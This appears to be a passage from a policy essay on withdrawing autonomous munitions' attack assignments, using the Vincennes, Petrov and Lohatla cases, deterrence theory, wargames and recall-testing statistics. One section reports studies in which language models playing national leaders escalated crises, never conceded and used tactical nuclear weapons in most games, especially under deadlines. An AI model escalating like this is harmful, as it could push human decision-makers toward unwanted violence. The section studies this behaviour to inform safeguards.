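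Even if the aircraft had been an F-14, that would not have shown that its pilot meant to attack. American crews had challenged 125 Iranian military aircraft in the previous month, while the last confirmed Iranian air attack on shipping had been in February. The crew in the control room barely distinguished between whether the aircraft was an F-14 and whether it was attacking.

The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. This was easier to judge from Sides because the airliner was not flying towards it.

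In a delegated rule, discretion to wait helps only if someone uses the extra time to gather evidence. A machine with a fixed instruction to fire at 20 miles would have fired at that distance. Rogers used his discretion to wait, but nobody checked the altitude, which the air-defence officer could have read from the console in front of him. Asking a higher authority did not help much either. The task force commander agreed to the engagement, provided the ship warned the aircraft first, but had no live data and depended on the ship's reports.

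The case does not prove that software would have done better. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computer. But the computer could not identify the type of aircraft, and a rule that treated any "assumed enemy" as a target would have made the airliner a target from the start. The captain's position also differed from that of the munitions' commander. Rogers believed that his crew might die if he waited, while the munitions' commander risks losing only part of a mission if the air raid is over.

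### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow where officers checked satellite warnings of a nuclear attack. Soviet relations with the United States were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier (National Park Service, *Stanislav Petrov*), and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise was cover for an invasion, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

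The first alarm indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and the computer rated this information highly reliable. Ground radars could not yet confirm or rule out a launch, because they can detect only warheads that have risen above the horizon. Waiting for the radars would have cut the leadership's warning time from perhaps 30 minutes to 15.

More alarms followed until the system had reported five launches. The General Staff appears to have been calling for information. Petrov still had no proof either way but reported a false alarm. The episode lasted about 25 minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*.

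Petrov's main reason was his belief that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today reports. His distrust was well informed. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time refining the system's software, which had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready.

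Forden and colleagues think sunlight caused the alarms. The satellite, the American missile field and the sun were almost in line that night, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensor. The system reported new launches as different clouds reflected the light. The five alarms therefore had one cause, so the fifth added almost no evidence of an attack beyond the first. The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite as a backup. It viewed the missile fields from a very different angle, so the same reflection could not cause false alarms from both satellites.

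Petrov's reasoning about the number of missiles fits the earlier calculation. Suppose the chance of an attack is again 1%, but only 2% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while a false alarm of this kind occurs on 5% of quiet nights. The chance of attack is then:

(0.01 × 0.02) ÷ (0.01 × 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.004

This alarm is evidence against an attack, because it looks so little like the attack Petrov had been told to expect. Software could apply the same test, but only if its designers had thought to make it compare the size of an apparent attack with what an enemy would plausibly do.

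The Petrov case supports choosing someone who knows how a warning system fails to check its warnings, and letting that person reject them. Petrov could not launch missiles, several command posts stood between him and anyone who could order a launch, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, so the case does not show that he alone prevented a nuclear war. His rule that a real attack would not begin with only five missiles could also fail, because an enemy who knew it might aim a first strike of that size at the command posts.

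The officers in the two cases were also treated differently. The Vincennes investigators recommended no discipline, and the defense secretary withdrew the one letter of censure. Petrov believed that Soviet investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for a flawed system. An officer who compared the two cases might conclude that firing on bad evidence is safer for a career than refusing to act.

The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, an article on military law, argues that people will hesitate to overrule autonomous weapons for fear of being wrong, and that governments must encourage them to step in when necessary. It also recommends holding people responsible for unjustified interventions, but not for reasonable ones that turn out badly. If the commander recalls the munitions on a report that was 83% likely to be true and it proves false, the recall was still a good decision. Unless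 the armed forces make this clear in advance, the commander may wait for certainty.

### Choices short of withdrawal

The commander can also restrict the assignment while looking for better evidence. Each choice in the table needs a working link.

| Choice | What the commander gives up | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Pause all attacks | 0.2 weapon-hours of searching per minute | One order resumes the search, if the link and fuel last |
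| Reduce the area | Attacks on radars outside the new boundary | Someone with authority to widen the assignment must restore the boundary |
| Attack defensive targets only | Attacks on radars that do not threaten friendly forces | Someone with the same authority must restore the target list |
| Require human approval for each attack | Attacks on radars that transmit only briefly, and all attacks while the link is down | One order removes the requirement |
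| Recall | The rest of the mission | Reversible only until the munition crashes or disarms itself |

A pause, or hold, is usually the best first step. A ten-minute pause uses up 2 of the roughly 30 weapon-hours that remain. If each munition has a 20% chance per hour of finding and attacking a radar, the pause prevents about 0.4 attacks on average, and there is an 83% chance that those attacks are no longer wanted. The commander should therefore pause unless losing a wanted attack is at least about five times as harmful as making an unwanted one. If the report turns out to be false, the radar that started transmitting at minute 95 will still be there unless its crew has driven it away.

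Reducing the search area may not prevent many attacks unless the commander also recalls some of the munitions. Suppose the commander halves the area to 500 km² but leaves all twelve munitions searching. Radars outside the new boundary are safe, but those inside face twice as much searching as before. If there are plenty of radars, the total number of attacks may hardly fall. A smaller area works best when the commander is worried about a particular place, such as a town where the delegations are meeting.

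If attacks were limited to defensive targets, the munitions would attack only radars that guide missiles against friendly aircraft and would spare early-warning radars. This works only if planners loaded separate descriptions of the two kinds of radar before launch. The restriction suits a period when crewed aircraft are still on their way home, because a complete pause would leave them unprotected. But it doesn't help determine what a radar's crew intends.

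If a human must approve each attack, the munition reports a radar and waits. The operator can compare its position with satellite images or the latest news before deciding. If this takes two minutes, a radar that transmits for one minute will escape. Approval also adds little except delay if operators agree to every request out of automation bias.

All these choices become riskier on a poor link, because a commander who gets one message through may not get a second. A munition that receives a pause and then loses contact will follow its lost-link default, and the commander can no longer choose between resuming and recalling. One solution is to include a time limit and a final action in the order, for example "hold for 30 minutes, then disarm unless told otherwise". If the commander expects only one more chance to reach the munitions, a recall may be better than a pause.

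Commanders can also come to take reversible steps automatically. On June 3, 1980, the bomber crews started their engines and soon shut them down. Strategic Air Command had the engines started again when the false numbers returned on June 6, although its officers already knew that the displays were unreliable. It ended that alert 13 minutes after the other command centres had closed their conference. A commander who pauses the munitions at every rumour will leave much of the mission undone, and an enemy may come to see each pause as weakness.

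### Language models in simulated crises

Armed forces are exploring the use of AI to analyse intelligence and suggest plans, so a commander might ask a language model whether to recall the munitions. To study how such models behave, researchers have had them play leaders in invented crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), an early study, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed considerably when the scenario was changed.

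The most detailed results come from Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, over 329 turns in total. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose at the same time.

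No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the other side, even when it was losing. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but the mildest action they chose was "Return to Start Line", which accounted for 45 choices, or 6.9% of the total. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. After one side made a nuclear threat or strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

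GPT-5.2 escalated much further in games with a deadline. On a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, its median peak was 900 in those games and 175 in games without a deadline. This is a concern for withdrawal decisions, which nearly always have a deadline, such as a cut-off point or the moment the fuel runs out.

Payne's simulation also created accidents by occasionally replacing a model's choice with a more violent one. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. Only the side that had made the original choice knew the result was unintended, so its opponent could not tell the accident from a deliberate attack. A government whose munition missed a recall and destroyed a radar would have similar difficulty explaining that it had not intended the strike.

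The scoring accounts for some of the aggression. Territory went to whichever side escalated more, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules did not reward a negotiated peace, so a model that refused to concede may simply have been playing well. GPT-5.2 also showed restraint in one scenario when it played against itself. The game lasted 40 turns, and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

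Other limits make it hard to apply the results to a real command post. The models played only against one another, so there is no comparison with how people would have behaved under the same scoring. There were only 21 games, and Payne could not fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the rest of the scenario. The companies have since released newer models. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that all the games were in English, and examines whether the cultural associations of other languages, such as Japanese, can make models more restrained.

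Payne's models were also making decisions as national leaders, not advising an officer about twelve munitions. But the results suggest two checks. The staff could require the model to make the case for a pause and for a recall whenever it makes the case for continuing. They could also ask it the same question with and without the time when the fuel runs out. If it recommends a pause only when it has no deadline, the commander knows that its advice depends on the deadline and not only on the evidence about the ceasefire.

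## How withdrawable and irrevocable assignments affect the other side

If an enemy government knows that the commander can recall the munitions, it may, for example, refuse a ceasefire for longer, hoping that the launching side will back down first. This is an argument from deterrence theory against recallable weapons, but planners have to weigh it against the risk that an attack nobody can stop will start or restart a war.

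### The argument for giving up control

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to do something by threatening harmful consequences. The threat is weak if the opponent doubts that anyone will carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling compared a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the car in full view of the other driver, who must then swerve to avoid a crash. Schelling also described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which a government that would never deliberately start a nuclear war takes steps that make a crisis harder to control, which raises the risk for both sides.

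The political scientist James Fearon distinguished tying one's hands from sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that would hurt them if they later backed down, such as making a public promise. They sink costs by spending money up front, such as by moving an army to the border. Launching recallable munitions does little of either, because the government can call them off and lose at most twelve aircraft. Launching munitions that nobody can recall ties the government's hands.

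*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) extends this argument to nuclear weapons launched by a computer. A computer does not take into account whether carrying out a threat would be suicidal unless it is programmed to. Schwartz and Horowitz regard such systems as extremely dangerous and ask only whether the systems would make threats more convincing.

Leaders may not want this kind of commitment. Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that they usually try to avoid binding themselves, so that they can control escalation. They can also make a firm threat with a recallable weapon. A president who has publicly promised to continue until the enemy meets a condition would suffer politically for recalling the munitions early.

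### What the other side must know, believe and do

In a game of chicken, a driver can throw the steering wheel out of the car where the other driver will see it, but an opponent can't see a change in software. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet doomsday machine deters nobody because Moscow has not yet announced it. A government that does announce such a system must still convince its opponent that there is no hidden override, and it has an obvious reason to lie. Schwartz and Horowitz think the opponent only has to see some chance that the claim is true. They suggest that a demonstration, or public and private statements, could make the claim more believable.

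The opponent also needs time to comply. A radar crew can switch off its transmitter in seconds if it knows about the threat, but a government may need hours to stop its army.

Finally, complying must make the opponent safer. Let q be the chance of the threatened attack if the opponent crosses the line, and r the chance that it comes anyway if the opponent complies. If G is what the opponent gains by crossing the line and L is what it loses in an attack, it should comply when:

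(q − r) × L > G

Making a weapon's assignment irrevocable usually raises q, the probability that it attacks if the opponent crosses the line. It can also raise r, the probability that it attacks even if the opponent complies, because nobody can stop the weapon after a false alarm or when the opponent complies late. The opponent's incentive to comply depends on the difference between q and r. Suppose a recallable system has a q of 0.7 and an r of 0.05, a difference of 0.65. If an irrevocable system has a q of 0.95 and an r of 0.4, the difference is only 0.55, so it is a weaker deterrent even though it is more likely to attack when the opponent crosses the line.

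The twelve munitions can enforce a demand only if their software can check whether the enemy has met it. A crew that keeps its radar off is safe, so the munitions discourage crews from transmitting even if nobody can recall them. But irrevocable munitions will keep attacking whether or not the enemy accepts a ceasefire, so once launched they give the enemy government no extra reason to accept one. If the launching side can recall them, it can offer to do so in exchange for a ceasefire.

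### Experiments with automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory on British participants. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacks the Russian forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version, Putin still decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system launches the weapon automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order.

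| Participants | Perceived chance of a nuclear strike if NATO attacks | Support for attacking | Perceived chance of an accidental strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12 points higher with automation | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

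In the 2023 survey, 20% of participants strongly opposed an attack when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when it was not. Participants in the automated group were told that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The researchers removed that sentence from the later surveys because a real system might have an override, and the effect on public support for an attack was then no longer statistically significant. The threat may be more effective when people think nobody can intervene, but the surveys used different participants.

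The responses from members of parliament are harder to explain. They put the chance of a nuclear strike at about 39% in both versions, yet were less willing to attack when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the automated system, or may have thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down.

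The 2023 results also show why r matters. Automation raised the perceived chance of a strike by 12 points if NATO attacked, and of an accidental strike by 13 points even if NATO held back. These changes roughly cancel out in the formula above. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident could persuade people to back down. But that fear is a reason to back down only if Russia would then switch the system off, in which case the threat works partly because Putin can still withdraw it.

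### How accidents spread between automatic systems

Chicken also leaves out the possibility that two automatic systems will trigger each other. Suppose a munition attacks a radar after the ceasefire, and nearby air-defence units switch on three more radars to look for the attacker. Those transmissions match the munitions' target description. If munitions attack 20% of the radars that switch on, each attack leads to 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 further attacks on average, and the chain averages 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 attacks, including the first. At 40%, each attack leads to an average of 1.2 more, and the chain can continue until all twelve munitions have been used.

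Nothing in this chain has malfunctioned. Something similar happened in the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading caused shares to lose about a trillion dollars in value within minutes before the market recovered. No authority can halt two armies the way a stock exchange can suspend trading for everyone.

Scharre argues that better testing can make failures in complex systems rarer but cannot eliminate them, so a human who can halt the weapon is a valuable fail-safe. That person can also help convince the enemy that an attack was a mistake. If one munition destroys a radar, the enemy has some reason to believe an apology if the other eleven then leave, but the apology will sound false if they keep searching. Horowitz points out that showing an attack was an accident is especially hard when software is involved.

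The danger is greatest when the weapons threaten something vital to the other side. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, warns that Russia or China might launch nuclear missiles if it detected swarms of American drones hunting its missile submarines or mobile launchers. Horowitz doubts that drones could soon track and destroy enough of them to prevent retaliation. But a government unsure of its ability to retaliate may still be frightened, and Horowitz expects such governments to be more tempted to automate their own forces.

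### What the wargames found

RAND, an American research institute, explored these dangers in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In its scenario, the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to counterbalance China, the dominant power in East Asia, and all four countries have autonomous weapons.

An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation describes the game's moves. During an exercise, the American and Japanese players set their warships' missile defences to full autonomy, and China only watched. Later, a Chinese AI system directed a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the American side. China then sank an uncrewed cargo ship and shot down uncrewed anti-submarine aircraft. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the game's first deaths. China then fired missiles at their fleets.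 Yuna Wong, one of the game's designers, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that it was "a different game after that".

The players used autonomy settings to signal resolve, but the signal had little visible effect. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. But in the published sequence of events, misjudgement seems at least as important as speed, since China may have considered attacks on uncrewed targets low-risk. RAND also thought that machines would be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. It judged that the safest mix was humans making decisions and machines doing the fighting, although the side that came closest to this in the game lost the initiative. This was a single game with no comparison group, so different players might have reached a different result.

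There is better evidence that losing an uncrewed aircraft can keep a crisis calmer. In *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022), 28 people with military experience formed seven teams and had 30 minutes to plan the American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally. Four randomly assigned teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed aircraft whose four crew members had died.

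None of the four drone teams recommended military strikes, while all three of the other teams did. The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, fighter escorts or a show of force. One player said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

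The seven teams were too few for statistical analysis, all represented the United States, and no opposing team could respond. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated drone losses to provoke stronger retaliation. He argues that drones make governments more willing to start confrontations, though usually less intense ones, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's report on a talk about his later book.

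Other research is less conclusive. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on randomised crisis games from 2023 in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* argues that uncrewed systems can increase both deliberate and inadvertent escalation, but The Forge, an Australian defence website, calls that analysis largely conceptual.

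The calming effect also gives little reason to expect the ceasefire to hold. Lin-Greenberg studied what happens when someone destroys an uncrewed aircraft, whereas in the example an uncrewed aircraft destroys a radar and may kill its crew. In that respect, the enemy is in the same position as the three teams that chose to strike back.

### Why the other side cannot see a recall

A munition looks much the same from the ground whether it is searching, holding or responding to a recall. Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a system is, and Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* says that autonomous and remotely piloted craft are hard to tell apart in practice. The enemy therefore may not know whether anyone is still controlling the munition. If it flies out of the area, it may have been recalled, or it may have lost its link and be waiting for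 an order to resume.

A short lull in the attacks is also weak evidence of a recall. At the lower attack rate used earlier, 20% per hour, twelve searching munitions have a 64% chance of making no attacks in ten minutes. An enemy officer who started with a 50% belief in the recall should raise it only to 61% after ten quiet minutes, but to 94% after a quiet hour.

Those figures apply only if the radars keep transmitting as usual. If the crews switch them off, the munitions have nothing to attack, so the crews can't tell from an hour without an attack whether the assignment has been withdrawn. They could find out by switching a radar on, but they might lose it.

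### Ways to make a withdrawal visible

A hotline is the quickest way to tell the other government about a recall. The United States and China have had a Defense Telephone Link since 2008, but International Crisis Group finds that the two governments have used such channels imperfectly and want different things from efforts to reduce risk. A call also reaches only a headquarters, which must then pass the news to the radar crews. The caller may also be lying, so details the other side can check are more useful than assurances.

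An announced exclusion zone gives the enemy a boundary and an end time, and helps civilians who never hear the call. The 1907 mine convention, which requires navies to announce danger zones, is a precedent. But the enemy also learns where the weapons are searching. Few commanders would accept that during fighting, but they have much less reason to keep the location secret after a ceasefire.

A visible return route would help the enemy see which munitions had been recalled. These could leave by an agreed exit, at a set height and with lights on, while munitions that had lost their link used a different route. The area is 47 km across its diagonal, so a recalled munition would need no more than about 26 minutes to reach the exit. Any still circling after that would probably have missed the recall. The enemy could count the departures with cameras or radars outside the area. A dishonest government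 could still send an armed munition along the agreed route, so the enemy would need some way to defend itself there.

The most ambitious remedy is an agreement made in advance. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which used notification and information sharing to reduce misunderstandings between their navies. Horowitz credits it with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict and proposes a similar agreement for autonomous systems, under which governments would notify one another about systems in the field and about accidents. Horowitz expects this to work best in peacetime and warns that governments may hesitate to share information that could help a rival improve its weapons.

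The retired submarine commander Tom Shugart took a related approach for CNAS (2024), drawing up measures that the United States and China could adopt for uncrewed craft. According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts then tested them in a tabletop exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea in which both countries had deployed large uncrewed forces. The experts concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules even if China refused to. In War on the Rocks, Shugart proposed extending existing US-Chinese agreements on maritime and air safety to uncrewed craft, which is probably easier than negotiating a new treaty. But a radar crew could not determine from collision-avoidance rules whether a munition had received a recall, so the two countries would have to add a signal for that purpose.

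Broader agreements look unlikely for now. In February 2026 the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Narrower agreements may still be possible, since the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

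### What the two sides should say about the twelve munitions

If the jamming continues at minute 90, the launching government cannot recall the munitions, but the enemy can protect its radars by switching them off or by stopping the jamming that blocks the recall. It will do so only if it knows about the danger, which gives the launching side a strong reason to admit that it has lost contact.

| What the launching side says | What this achieves | What it gives away |
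|---|---|---|
| Up to twelve munitions are searching this area for radars | Crews know which radars to switch off | The search area and the type of target |
| The last will run out of fuel at minute 240 | The enemy knows when the danger ends | The munitions' endurance |
| We will recall them if you stop jamming | The enemy has a reason to open the link | That jamming works |
| You may shoot them down | The enemy can defend itself without breaking the ceasefire | Up to twelve aircraft |

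Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that the launching government could accept losing the aircraft. However, the enemy would be safer using guns or missiles that do not depend on a radar the munitions can recognise, because switching on such a radar could draw an attack.

In return, the enemy should report when it has ordered its crews to stop transmitting and jamming, and which crews it has not reached. Both sides should agree that after any attack, they will use the hotline before they retaliate.

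If the jamming stops 20 minutes after the ceasefire and a group recall takes two more minutes, the exposure falls from 30 weapon-hours to 4.4 (12 × 22 ÷ 60). If every radar of the right type is off after ten minutes, the munitions have targets for only 2 weapon-hours. But a few crews may miss the order, and all twelve munitions could then converge on the few radars still transmitting.

The enemy may suspect a trick, because switching off its radars would make an air raid easier. The launching side can make the request less alarming by grounding its crewed aircraft and limiting the request to radars inside the area, so that the enemy could still use radars outside it to watch for a raid. A shorter assignment would help even more. If the munitions' permission to attack expired at minute 120, the enemy would have to keep the radars inside the area off for 30 minutes instead of 150.

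The notice should reach the enemy before the ceasefire takes effect, because it will look like an excuse if it arrives after a munition has destroyed a radar. The planners could draft it before launch and give it to the negotiators along with the expiry time. If the planners are unsure how many munitions are still flying, they should give the highest possible number. An enemy that was told to expect twelve, and switched its radars back on after counting twelve, is unlikely to believe that a thirteenth was a mistake.

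## Testing whether an assignment can be withdrawn

A government that offers to recall twelve munitions in exchange for a ceasefire needs to know that the recall works. One successful demonstration, on a clear day with an operator who expects it, proves that the function exists but is weak evidence that it will work when the link is jammed or the crew is in its fourth hour on shift.

### Seven tests

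The tests below use the figures from the example. The munitions need ten seconds to receive a recall, check it and turn away. They treat the link as lost after 60 seconds without a heartbeat signal. Their permission to attack is assumed to end at minute 120.

| What to test | What counts as a pass | Early sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery of a recall | The munition turns away within ten seconds, at full range and under the expected jamming | Recalls arrive, but need more attempts as the range grows |
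| Obedience in every mode | Each order produces the mode that the designers specified | The munition acknowledges an order and stays in its old mode |
| Partial or lost link | The lost-link default starts after 60 seconds, and a munition that can hear but not reply still obeys | Munitions in the same place declare the link lost at different times |
| Expiry | No attack begins after minute 120, even with satellite time jammed | The munitions' clocks drift apart during the flight |
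| Conflicting orders | A recall prevails over a confirmation, whichever arrives first | The outcome changes with the order of arrival |
| The whole group | All twelve obey, or the console identifies any that have not | Replies arrive later as the number of munitions rises |
| A tired crew with incomplete information | The crew sends the right order before the cut-off point | Late in the shift, the crew confirms faster and checks less |

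Before the first flight, testers should write down exactly what counts as passing each test. For example, a munition that begins a 60-second dive at 119:30 passes the expiry test in the table, but it hits its target radar at 120:30 and would break a ceasefire that began at minute 120. If nothing may explode after minute 120, permission to begin a dive has to end at minute 119.

Ground tracking, rather than the munition's own acknowledgement, should decide whether it obeyed.

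The mode logic is the easiest part to test thoroughly. Four modes and four orders give 16 combinations, and testing every sequence of two different orders from each mode adds 48. A simulator running the munition's real software could run all 64 cases overnight and repeat them with different gaps between the orders, since conflicts often depend on timing. Testing the radio link also requires real flights, because a simulator reproduces only the interference that its programmers thought of.

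Faults that affect only one direction of a communication link are easy to overlook. A munition with a broken receiver may keep reporting its position normally, so the operators have no reason to suspect that it cannot receive their commands. Testers should therefore disable each direction of the link separately.

The crew test should come without warning near the end of a shift. It could include a news report of a ceasefire, no word from headquarters and one munition that has stopped responding. The report should be false in some runs so that crews don't learn to recall the munitions every time. The test should also differ from any script the crew has seen, because Patriot crews' errors tended to reappear when events departed from a familiar script.

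Testers should also count the missions lost to false alarms and forged recalls, because a munition that disarmed itself at every burst of static would pass most of these tests but be useless. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense defines minimising failure as meeting mission objectives at an acceptable level of risk, and rules out "never engaging targets" as the goal.

### How many successes are enough

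Suppose a recall fails with probability p, and each test is independent of the others. The chance that n tests in a row all succeed is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a munition's recall fails 1% of the time, the chance of 299 successful tests in a row is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. The chance is even lower if the failure rate is higher. Statisticians therefore describe 299 straight successes as showing, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A run of 298 is not quite enough, because its chance is 5.004%.

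For other numbers of tests, a shortcut called the rule of three gives an estimate. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound by the rule of three | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 22% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.1% | 5.0% |
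| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Even if all twelve munitions are recalled successfully in a test, the recall failure rate could still be about one in five.

If one test fails, the testers need 473 tests in total to support the same claim. They have to set the number of tests in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will sometimes pass a bad weapon by luck. If engineers change the recall software after a failure, the count starts again because the earlier successes came from a different version.

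Even a 1% failure rate per munition may be too high for a group. If each of the twelve munitions independently misses a recall 1% of the time, the chance that at least one misses it is 11%. To show that a group recall fails less than 1% of the time, testers would need 299 successful group recalls in a row, or 3,588 individual ones.

Testing recalls need not use up thousands of aircraft, because a munition with an inert warhead could receive dozens of recalls during a four-hour flight if the testers let it resume after each one. But those recalls would all involve the same receiver, place and day's weather, so thirty from a single flight are weaker evidence than one from each of thirty flights. Crew tests will always be scarce. If twenty crews all pass, up to 14% of similar crews could still fail.

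The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but does not set a pass mark. It has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. A programme office therefore has to justify its own pass mark, which should depend on how much harm one unwanted attack could do.

### What an adversary does to the figures

The 1% bound applies only to the mix of conditions in the tests. Suppose 290 of the 299 recalls took place over a clear link and nine under heavy jamming. The bound is correct overall, but nine successes under heavy jamming are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28% in that condition. A commander in a crisis is likely to face heavy jamming, so the testers should report each condition separately.

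An adversary who adapts causes a more serious problem, because the calculation assumes that conditions arise by chance. Suppose a jamming pattern always blocks the recall but would come up in only 0.5% of randomly chosen test runs. There is a 22% chance that 299 such runs would all miss it. The testers would then report a failure rate below 1%, which would be correct for random conditions. But an enemy who discovered the pattern would use it every time, and the recall would always fail.

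More random testing does little to show whether a recall would work against an adversary trying to defeat it. The directive requires weapons to function against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", so testing needs a red team, specialists who try to defeat the recall. They should know the design, choose their own methods and be free to change them after each attempt. If they fail for two months, a reviewer learns that the recall withstood that team for that long, but can't calculate a success rate from the result.

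The red team should also try to make recalls fail at the worst moment, since an enemy might want an unwanted attack to happen. Gallego warned in June 2026 that adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause incidents that make the United States lose its bases in allied countries. Earlier test results may also no longer apply once an enemy recovers a crashed munition, because it can take the receiver apart.

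### Retesting after an update

A software change can break a recall even if it leaves the recall code untouched. Suppose an update adds a mode in which a munition listens silently for radars and stops monitoring its own radio to save power. A recall sent while the munition is in this mode would have no effect.

After a weapon's first operational tests, the Department of Defense requires testing of any further change to confirm that it has not degraded "critical safety features". Testers must look for new operating states, such as the listening mode, and use automated tools where feasible. Each new or revised state then undergoes additional tests at the direction of the Pentagon's testing office. The rule applies however the armed forces bought the weapon.

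The directive also requires tests of weapons that use AI to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms with new data. Before fielding, senior reviewers must verify that the team can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. If munitions began mistaking a civilian weather radar for a military one, for example, the armed forces would want a correction within days.

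These two demands conflict because a team that updates its software every week cannot fly 299 recalls after each update. It could instead run the 64 mode cases in a simulator after every update and add 59 recalls using real receivers on the ground, which would support a bound of 5% for those conditions. The team would run the full series after any change to the radio, the modes or the handling of orders. A team that skips the full series because "only the target library changed" should have to show that the new library cannot affect anything else.

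Rapid reprogramming takes place between missions. The directive doesn't require munitions to be reprogrammable in flight, so rapid reprogramming would not help after a ceasefire at minute 90.

### The gun at Lohatla

On October 12, 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 15 at the army's Lohatla training centre. The gun turned and fired where nobody wanted it to, and nothing stopped it in time. Unlike the munitions, it did not choose its own targets.

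The soldiers were on their first exercise with live ammunition. Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, and technicians had just repaired the one that failed, according to Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). When that gun fired, its mount swung 90 degrees to the left.

Accounts of how long the gun fired differ widely. The defence minister told parliament that it fired eight shells in two seconds, according to *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008). The Mail & Guardian report on the minister's statement puts the burst at an eighth of a second. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007), a newspaper report from the day after the accident, described hundreds of shells, emptied magazines and an officer who tried and failed to stop the gun. Nobody could have reacted fast enough to use a stop button if the minister was right, but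 if *9 killed in army horror* was right, the officer had time to act and no working control.

The army's board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure in the linkage between a selector lever and the gearbox that turns the gun. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reported that ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins, and that a pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country. The manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests. The police also ruled out software and negligence as causes.

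Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed this. He told Engelbrecht that the gun was apparently missing the end-stops that would have kept it from swinging outside its permitted arc and cut off its electrical and hydraulic power. Young also told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen one of these guns go out of control several times during earlier trials, and had heard that the manufacturer had warned against fully automatic control. Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007) reports that an analyst from the defence publisher Jane's thought a mechanical fault more likely than a software one, but suggested a different fault, in which a jammed shell set off other ammunition. In Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report*, an opposition politician demanding the board's report asked why another set of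 safety pins had not held the gun in place.

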